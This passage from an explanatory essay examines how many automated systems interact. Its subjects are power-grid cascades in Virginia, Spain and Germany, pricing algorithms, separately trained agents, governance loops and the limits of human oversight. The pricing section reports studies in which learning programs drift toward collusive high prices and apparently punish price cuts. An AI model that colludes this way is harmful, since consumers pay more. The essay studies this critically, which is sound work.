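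The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than PJM's reported total of roughly 3,800 MW, and PJM doesn't explain the difference. Its total is close to the fall in demand across its whole region, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, so other customers may have started using slightly more power in the meantime, or the two figures may come from different times. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz, and reports that operators brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. As far as PJM's account shows, nobody lost power because of the imbalance.

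After the 2024 event, NERC warned that the risk could increase quickly as data centres grew. The third event was about two and a half times as large as the first, and by then only the size of the joint behaviour was a surprise. The remedy under discussion is a ride-through rule. In September, PJM (2026) proposed requiring large users to stay connected during faults that the grid clears normally. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both organisations sent proposals to the federal regulator in November.

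### The Iberian blackout

Spain's solar plants had passed the frequency test that Germany's failed. In ENTSO-E's 2012 survey, small Spanish plants stayed connected up to 51 Hz, and large renewable plants switched off at staggered frequencies. But on 28 April 2025, a voltage problem still cut power across Spain and Portugal. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours.

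A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's presentation of its findings, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the full 472-page report, give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power on the grid oscillates twice. Operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
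| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and with it 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
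| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Spanish rules had most renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. A hypothetical plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW. So when the plants reduced output, the voltage rose. When a plant disconnected because the voltage was too high, it stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, which raised the voltage further for the plants that remained.

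A cascade dies out if each loss causes a smaller one, and grows if each causes a larger one. In Spain, the losses grew from 355 MW to 727 MW and then 928 MW. In Virginia, the second wave of losses was about 37% as large as the first, and there was no third. The two cases differ in the same way as two controllers and three, although the comparison is rough because other things were also raising the voltage in Spain.

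Several other defences were missing or too slow. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand, and only about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had switched some of the reactors off minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The automatic defence plans worked as designed, but they were built for a shortage of power. They work mainly by disconnecting customers, and losing customers is what made the voltage rise in Virginia.

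The voltage rules didn't fit together. On the 400 kV network, Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV, as in most of Europe, while Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The Spanish grid could therefore lawfully run at a voltage at which some generators could lawfully disconnect. Neither Spanish rule looks reckless alone, but someone who read both could have noticed that the margin between the two limits was at most 5 kV.

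Not everything could have been foreseen from the rules, because some equipment didn't follow them. The panel found plants whose protection was set to disconnect below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Some power stations seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators couldn't observe or control most of them.

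The panel blames no single cause. Its simulations indicate that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning generators, which many commentators had called for, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe once the disconnections had begun. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) notes the panel's caveat that the data behind these conclusions are incomplete, particularly on generators that disconnected before the blackout. Investigators with a legal mandate and almost a year couldn't establish what all the equipment had done, so nobody could have predicted every step in advance.

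### Two sellers that learn

Nearly all the equipment in these cases followed fixed settings. The devices changed their output but didn't learn, and they affected each other through voltage and frequency, without exchanging messages. The cases are strong evidence that simple rules can combine badly, but much weaker evidence about systems that change their own policies in response to one another.

The best-known experiments on that question concern prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two companies whose software repeatedly sets a price for competing products. Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of the long-run profit from choosing each price *p* in each situation *s*, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round.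 After every round it updates one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation]

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ determines how much future profit counts. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The program tries many prices at random at first, then gradually settles on those with the highest estimates.

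This rule makes no reference to cooperation, and the programs could communicate only through their prices. They still learned to charge more than the competitive price. On a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is what a monopoly would earn, they typically reached 70% to 90%. This fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, the mechanism that keeps human cartels together.

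Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which allowed a test outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station changed its prices. The first version of their study, from 2020, found that when two stations competed only with each other, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software but didn't change if only one had. The rise began about a year after adoption, which would fit slow learning. But the researchers couldn't see the software, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts or had raised margins in some other way.

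Later work has mostly confirmed the high prices in the simulations but questioned the explanation for them. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the original experiment and suggests that, after any shock, the programs may simply return to the price they have learned, without a strategy for punishing anyone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites an argument by Abada and Lambin that the programs end up with high prices because they explore too little. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which enough exploration removed the effect, and notes little evidence that companies use Q-learning much for pricing.

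In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the punishment idea most directly. They trained pairs of programs, switched learning off and calculated the best way for one to undercut the other. A price cut lasting a single round didn't pay in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best undercutting strategy raised profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept their prices high because they had never tried this strategy, not because a rival would have made it unprofitable.

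They also paired programs from separate training runs, with learning still off, and coordination fell by 80%. The programs were copies of the same learning software with the same objective, but they behaved quite differently with a new partner than with the one they had trained with. This matters well beyond pricing, because an inspector who knew every line of the code and every entry in one program's table would still not know what a pair of them would do.

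Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn high prices, which was once a reason not to worry about pricing algorithms colluding. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that a more modern algorithm can learn high prices much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

### Separately trained partners on the same road

Recent experiments have used the same swap in tasks that involve movement. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving software in simulation in five independent runs, then tested the resulting drivers together on simulated roads in all 25 possible pairings. The drivers did about as well with drivers from other runs as with copies of themselves. The runs therefore had not developed private habits, such as who yields at a junction, that work only between copies, which had been the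 concern.

The result is encouraging for self-driving cars, but all five runs used the same training method and differed only in their random starting points. Cars from five manufacturers would differ far more. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) varied the training method as well. Two software agents shared the controls in a real-time task where they had to steer sideways and correct tilt. Some agents were trained by one of two common methods that use a varied pool of practice partners, and their performance depended on how that pool had been produced. This mattered less for agents that had practised with partners limited in ways modelled on human cognition. The comparison slightly favours this second group, because some of the test partners were produced by the same procedure as their practice partners.

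Together with the pricing study, these experiments suggest that the habits two systems develop with each other matter most when nothing outside the software determines the right behaviour. No particular high price is correct, so a pair of pricing programs can settle on any of several, and a program new to the pair won't have learned which. Driving is more constrained, because a car that drifts out of its lane hits something whoever its partner is. That would explain the different results, though none of the experiments tested the explanation.

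The signs on I-24 all run copies of one policy, so they don't raise the question of how separately developed systems behave together. That question would arise if a neighbouring state connected signs with its own policy, or on a street where the batteries come from several companies and all of them learn.

A system's partner can also be a person, and simulated people may be poor substitutes for real ones. In the shared-control experiment, human participants took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt. Agents with human-like limits took 131 milliseconds, slightly less than the 146 milliseconds taken by agents without those limits. A controller could pass a test of how it works with people because the simulated person reacts in about half the time a real person needs.

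### What a test of the whole system can catch

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, grid engineers connect a real device to a computer that simulates the rest of the network. DNV, a certification company that promotes this method, argues that it would have shown the 50.2 Hz problem before it arose, and that testing inverters one at a time could not have. That is right, provided the engineers simulate the number of inverters that will exist in ten years rather than today's number. In a good test, engineers would keep adding devices until something fails and report how many it took.

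In Virginia, a simulation could have shown both the count to three and the second wave, but the information it needed was missing. The settings belonged to the data centres' owners and their suppliers, and NERC learned about the counting scheme by talking to the owners after 1,500 MW had disconnected. It then advised grid companies to demand models of how large users respond to disturbances. Wharton expects the first new national standards to require data on when data centres disconnect, what they can ride through and how they recover.

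A simulation of the Spanish grid could have shown how little margin the voltage rules left, and that solar plants would push the voltage up as they disconnected. But it would have predicted that plants would disconnect later than they did, because it would have used the required settings, and some plants were set differently. It also couldn't have included rooftop systems whose behaviour no operator knew. To find such faults, engineers would have to inspect real equipment or investigate each time a plant disconnects unexpectedly on an ordinary day, as the panel recommends.

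Tests also cover only what somebody decides to simulate. ENTSO-E's 2014 study was a good test of the whole continental grid, but it modelled frequency, so repeated runs would not have produced a voltage cascade.

Learned behaviour is harder to test because the result holds only for the particular systems tested together. A test of a street's batteries therefore has to include every company's current software, and no company can run that test alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns software agents from different organisations, points out that no organisation can accurately simulate the others' agents, and calls for shared facilities where each can enter its own. A company could submit its software to such a facility without showing it to competitors, but the batteries would keep learning after the test, so the results might no longer hold.

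A limit can still work without anyone predicting the joint result, as the German cap on power draw does. Suppose a connection rule forbids any battery to correct more than 3% of a voltage error in one step, whatever it has learned. With fifty batteries, the joint gain is then between 0 and 1.5, and in the simple model the error can't grow, even if every battery follows a different policy and changes it daily. But the network operator has to keep count of the batteries, because the guarantee holds for at most sixty-six.

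## Can people judge and correct the whole in time?

A limit that works for up to 66 batteries protects a street only if someone notices a 67th and either refuses to connect it or lowers the limit for every battery before the voltage starts to swing.

People who correct joint machine behaviour in this way run the outer loop. They need a measure of the joint result, such as the voltage at the end of the line, and a standard to compare it with, such as the permitted range. Somebody must have the authority to change the rules when the result doesn't meet the standard, and the correction must come soon enough to help.

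The loop fails if any of these is missing. Spain's grid operators had voltage limits and some authority to enforce them, but couldn't observe most rooftop solar systems. The residents of Leonia could see the traffic on their streets and didn't want it, but their borough lacked the authority to keep it out.

### Governance as a control system

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, models the governance of AI systems as a loop of this kind. Basir, who works in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada, objects that principles such as fairness rarely come with a number, a limit and a means of enforcement. The stack has six layers:

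1. The people with a stake in the system name their values, and engineers turn each value into a number with a limit.
2. Designers model whom the system could harm and how its effects could spread.
3. Engineers build in safeguards, such as a rule that passes uncertain cases to a person.
4. The interface records how people use the system, for instance how often they accept its advice without checking, and slows them down if they rely on it too much.
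5. Auditors monitor the running system for results that drift past the limits.
6. A governance board reviews the alerts, changes the limits and can order a return to an earlier version. A council of affected people advises it.

Software takes the fast actions, such as throttling a service, while the board takes the slow ones, such as ordering new training. This division makes sense for machines that act every few seconds, because the board can approve the fast actions in advance. Basir also wants each intervention to be the smallest that brings the system back within its limits.

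The stack's sample scorecard tracks fairness, people's autonomy, the clarity of explanations, and the mental load on users. None of these measures would show that a power line was overloaded. Engineers could add the line's load as a fifth measure, since the method works for any quantity with a limit, but someone would first have to recognize the need for it.

The autonomy score also depends heavily on definitions. It is 1 minus the share of decisions that software makes alone, and the scorecard's minimum is 0.80. Basir counts a decision as automatic if nobody could meaningfully review, override or contest it. Software makes about 193,000 decisions a day for the 67 speed limit signs on I-24. The score for these signs is close to 1 if the operators' ability to step in counts as a chance to override, but close to 0 if somebody has to have reviewed each speed limit.

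Basir's formula for updating the rules also has a gap, because it adds new or revised limits to the existing set but never removes any. Taken literally, it would have left Germany's inverters with two instructions at 50.2 Hz, one to switch off immediately and one to reduce power gradually.

The stack checks that any two cooperating vehicles' estimates of the situation differ by no more than a set amount. If the uncertainty in their estimates is too high, the vehicles slow down, leave larger gaps or hand control to a person. The check would catch a car with a faulty sensor, but not an error that all the vehicles share. Germany's inverters would have passed because they all measured the same frequency.

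Basir offers three case studies as evidence, on hospital triage, cooperating vehicles and eligibility for public services. They describe how the stack would apply but include no measurements from a system in use. Basir leaves building and evaluating working versions to future research, so the stack is more useful as a checklist of the parts a loop needs than as proof that such a loop works.

### What delay does to a correction

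Delay can make a sensible correction harmful, so it deserves more attention than Basir gives it. Basir treats late reports as one of several sources of measurement error and does not guarantee that the loop will be stable.

In an invented example, a street's evening peak is 10 kW above its target. Once a month, a residents' committee adjusts the fee for charging cars to remove half of the excess shown in its latest report. If the report is up to date, the excess falls to 5 kW, then 2.5, and soon disappears. If the report is four months old, it still shows 10 kW after the fee has begun to work, so the committee raises the fee five times. By then the peak is 15 kW below the target, and people are leaving their cars uncharged unnecessarily. Because the committee also learns about this four months late, the swings grow.

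| Age of the report | Share corrected each month | Excess at the start, in kW | After 2 months | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 | After 10 | After 12 | After 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to date | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0 | −10.0 | −17.5 | −15.0 | −2.5 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
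| 4 months | 0.1 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In general, if each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error from *d* steps ago,

next error = current error − *k* × (error *d* steps ago)

and the error settles only if *k* is above 0 and below

2 × sin(π / (2(2*d* + 1)))

with the angle in radians. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two and about 0.35 with four.

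The formula comes from the case where the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. A steady swing changes fastest as it passes zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak. The correction is strongest when it responds to the peak, *d* + ½ steps later, counting to the middle of the step in which the error changes. A quarter of a cycle must therefore last *d* + ½ steps, and a whole cycle 4*d* + 2. A wave of height 1 with that cycle length changes by at most 2 × sin(π / (4*d* + 2)) in one step, and this is the value of *k* that keeps the swing steady. Any larger *k* makes the swings grow.

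A committee with old figures can avoid the swings by making smaller corrections, as in the last row of the table, but then it takes more than a year to solve the problem. It could do better by keeping track of the changes it has already made. A member who knows that the effects of four fee increases have yet to appear in the reports can argue for waiting, provided someone can roughly estimate those effects.

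The formula also assumes that the problem stands still while people deliberate. In Germany and Virginia it grew.

### Germany's inverters: slow to see, slow to retrofit

The German rule that required small generators to switch off at 50.2 Hz dates from 2005. Events at wind farms in November 2006 were a warning, but the study that worked out how to change the existing solar installations came only in 2011.

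In 2012, the government ordered new settings for new and existing systems, but exempted those of 10 kW or less. According to pv magazine, about 400,000 installations needed a change, more than the roughly 315,000 in the 2011 study. By August 2014, installers had reached only about half of the 400,000. The programme was late even for some 90,000 larger systems, because network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers all had to take part.

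Changing the rule for new inverters was relatively easy, but finding and adjusting equipment that people had bought in good faith under the old rule was expensive.

### Data centres: quick to see, slow to regulate

About 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid in Virginia on 10 July 2024, and NERC published its review within six months. The review left basic questions open, including what counts as a large load and whether the owners of large loads should be subject to NERC's standards. NERC had measured the problem but had no authority over the companies whose settings caused it.

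| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW disconnects in Virginia |
| 8 January 2025 | NERC publishes its review |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 MW disconnects again |
| 3 November 2025 | NERC publishes draft guidance for comment |
| 4 May 2026 | NERC issues an urgent alert to the industry |
| 16 July 2026 | The federal regulator orders binding standards |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW disconnects |
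| 1 August 2026 | A ride-through rule takes effect in Texas |
| October 2026 | The first national standards pass NERC's final ballot |
| 16 November 2026 | PJM proposes its own ride-through rule |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for NERC to file its first standards |
| 16 January 2027 | Proposed start of PJM's rule |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for NERC's plan for further standards |
| Later in 2027 | Expected national ride-through standards |

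Consultation took up much of this time. NERC's action plan (2026) reports more than 800 comments on the draft guidance, followed by a two-day conference in February. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) explains that a Level 3 alert urges the industry to take specific steps. NERC (2026) intended this alert as a stopgap while it rewrote its standards and the criteria for who must follow them.

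In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then ordered NERC to file its first standards by the end of the year, because the risk called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The largest event so far happened six days after the order.

The first standards mostly improve the measuring part of the loop. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the drafts as of August. They would require owners to install recorders, follow grid operators' instructions and, at least every 13 months, update the data on how their equipment responds to disturbances. With such data, NERC could have known about the counting scheme in Virginia before it caused trouble.

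These standards won't stop data centres disconnecting, though, because the first phase has no ride-through requirement. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they have passed NERC's final ballot, but as of mid-October still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. Patel reports that NERC sent FERC a proposal in November.

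Regional bodies have moved faster on ride-through. The Texas rule covers voltage, frequency and how quickly a data centre may return to full power. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rule as a national baseline, with local changes where a grid needs them. PJM (2026) would require new sites to show, before they connect, that they can ride through faults. Existing sites would have a year to comply, so some of the equipment that disconnected in 2024 would not have to meet the requirement until January 2028 at the earliest.

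Germany and Virginia lost time at different stages:

| Stage | Inverters in Germany | Data centres in Virginia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From first warning to study | 4 to 5 years | 6 months |
| From study to ride-through rule | About 1 year | About 2 years, if PJM's proposal takes effect on time |
| From rule to changed equipment | More than 2 years for the first half | 1 year, under PJM's proposal |

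Better measurement would have helped Germany most. Virginia already had it but had to wait until somebody got authority over the data centres. The one-year allowance looks optimistic after Germany's experience. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, supports coordinating the settings but warns that some changes will take several years and that some existing sites can't ride through faults at all.

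The delay has been tolerable so far because the events in Virginia didn't destabilise the grid, but the margin is shrinking. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. It believes its proposed rule would have reduced the effects of the July event. David Souder, one of its directors, told members that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system". Germany's retrofits support that view.

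The delay is also hard to excuse because PJM had dealt with a similar problem before. Wind and solar plants in its region had similar settings that disconnected them too easily, and PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. Nobody applied the lesson to large electricity users until they caused the same trouble.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The evidence that people can oversee the machines by checking their decisions as they happen is weak, so these checks may not make up for rules that take years to change.

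*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how much people add on questions where an AI system has low confidence. People alone answered 28.4% correctly, and the system alone answered 37.7%. When people were shown the system's top two answers, they got 38.3% right, only 0.6 percentage points more than the system alone. They gained mainly by adopting the system's correct suggestions, and seldom by overriding its errors.

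A test of oversight ideally includes planted errors, so that researchers know exactly what people should have corrected. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this design. Education experts received identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was too harsh for some and too lenient for others. A label told some experts that the score came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. According to PsyPost, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, and the researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one. Because the labels were assigned at random, the researchers could isolate their effect on the corrections.

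A traffic centre or a grid control room could run a similar test by planting known faults in a simulator and counting how many its staff correct. Few organisations seem to do so. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a member of the research team says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

Oversight can get harder as machines improve. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article from the Wharton business school, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how to keep people vigilant. When errors are rare, people spend nearly all their effort reviewing correct output, so an organisation has to pay them much more to keep looking carefully. If one in 100,000 of the speed limits on I-24 were dangerously wrong, staff would have to check about 193,000 limits a day to find two.

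In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that overseers sometimes introduce errors into accurate or fair results, and that people rely on AI both too much and too little.

None of this evidence comes from people supervising physical equipment, and marking a student's essay is very different from watching a power grid. The operator's task is, if anything, harder, because a teacher can take time over one essay, while an operator has to judge the combined effect of many machines that may act again within seconds.

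### Seconds, minutes and months

People's chances of correcting a joint decision depend heavily on how much time they have. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the failure of the last link to France, which was too little time for anyone to understand what was happening, choose a response and carry it out. Decisions made that fast have to follow rules that people wrote beforehand.

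Operators can correct an imbalance within minutes if they have prepared. When data centres disconnected on 22 July 2026, PJM's staff reduced generation to match the lower demand rather than trying to stop the disconnections. They brought the imbalance within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. They had a continuous measure of the imbalance, a clear limit, the authority to give orders to power stations, and enough time. They would have had none of these if they had needed to decide whether each data centre was right to disconnect.

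People who review a rule over months already know that something went wrong, so they don't have to find a rare error among thousands of good decisions. They can compare recordings from several places and question the owners, as NERC's staff did after the first event in Virginia. The poor results of experiments on catching errors one at a time are therefore no reason to doubt this kind of review.

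A review usually starts after a sudden event. A controller that keeps a house at the bottom of its comfort range never causes such an event, and neither does a routing service that sends a few more cars down a street each month. People will correct the harm in these cases only if somebody measures the results regularly, even when nothing has failed.

### Ways for the public to judge the whole

Engineers and regulators carry out most of the reviews described so far. The public can also help judge joint results in several ways, or at least see how others judge them.

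| Method | What people can learn from it | Main weakness for joint decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | Why a sudden failure happened | Slow harm doesn't trigger one |
| Audit | Whether results meet a stated standard | An audit of one system can miss the combined effect |
| Citizen panel | Which results people would accept | The organisers choose what the panel considers |
| Appeal | Whom a decision has harmed | There may be no single decision to contest |
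| Star rating | How much control citizens have | A well-controlled system can still give bad results |

An incident report on a joint failure has to start from the systems' combined effect. Savalia points out that a data centre's log shows only a successful switch to backup power. If NERC had waited for the owners to report failures, it might have received no reports, because nothing inside their buildings had failed. Meier describes a planned standard that would make owners report unexpected behaviour, look for the root cause and propose a remedy. The standard will work best if a fall in total demand can also trigger a report.

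An audit can be done before anything fails. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* distinguishes audits of a system's reasoning, its code and its impact. Only an impact audit of the whole street could detect fifty batteries charging at once. The paper argues that auditors must be independent of the people they audit, and that systems that keep learning need continuous monitoring. But the audits it recommends are voluntary, so a battery company could ignore an auditor's finding that its product contributes to the evening peak.

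Citizen panels can help set the standard, for example by deciding how long cyclists should wait at a junction so that buses run on time. Appeals are more useful for measuring how well the rules work. One complaint about a junction may be due to bad luck, but forty suggest a bad rule. To see that pattern, somebody has to count the complaints together instead of just answering each one separately. The count will still leave out people who don't know that software controls the lights, or who have no time to complain.

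Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, wants to rate public systems from one to five stars on how much democratic control citizens have over them (Vos, 2025, *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic*). A system would score higher if citizens could object to its decisions, see the values behind it and contribute through panels.

Veluwenkamp is developing the model with a case study of smart traffic lights. These use cameras to decide, for instance, whether cyclists go first in a downpour or whether a lorry full of sugar beet gets priority during the harvest. He finds it hard to learn how the lights make such choices, and sees no politician who could be held to account for them. He says public bodies tend to choose this software on technical grounds, although politicians from different parties might want it to do different things.

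The rating would show people who would never read an audit that a system has no complaints procedure. It would also suit a city's traffic lights fairly well, because the city council has the authority to change them. But it measures how people can influence a system, not what the system does, so a junction could earn five stars even if cyclists have to wait a long time there. The rating would be harder to apply to a traffic jam caused jointly by the city's lights, a navigation service and a motorway that the national government runs. Each of the three might deserve a good rating, and citizens would still have nobody to ask about the jam.

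### When the measure becomes the target

Any of these measures can lose its value once people have a reason to improve the number instead of what it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law. The carers with proximity sensors could have looked good on a dashboard by just standing next to residents, and a council could earn a star for a complaints form that nobody reads. A company could raise its autonomy score in Basir's stack by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, though the experiments on oversight suggest the employee would catch few errors.

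Thresholds create the same temptation. NERC's new standards apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. Savalia describes earlier draft criteria that started at 20 MW. Suppose a developer builds ten separate 49 MW sites instead of one 490 MW site. None of the ten has to meet the standards, but they may all react to the same voltage dip, and the grid would then lose as much load as if the single site had disconnected. NERC's definition makes this harder by allowing several buildings to count as one site, even if they have more than one grid connection, but it can't prevent the problem if the sites are truly separate.

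One remedy is to put owners who conceal their settings at a disadvantage. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners who don't know a data centre's settings to assume that the centre disconnects whenever the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and doesn't return for the rest of the simulation. Every dip in Virginia in 2024 was deeper and longer than that. An owner whose equipment performs better can have the site modelled accurately, but has to provide evidence. This gives owners with good equipment a reason to disclose their settings, and withholding them no longer makes a site look safe.

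Another is to measure the same thing in more than one way. Basir recommends random inspections, as well as interviews to check whether people's experience matches the scores. On I-24, cameras revealed missed warnings that did not show up in the signs' own radar data.

Under NERC's draft standards, owners would have to document that the settings in their computer models match those in the equipment, and recorders at the grid connection would capture what happens during a real fault. An owner might prepare the equipment for an announced test and change the settings afterwards undetected. A real fault comes without warning, so the recording reflects the settings actually in use.
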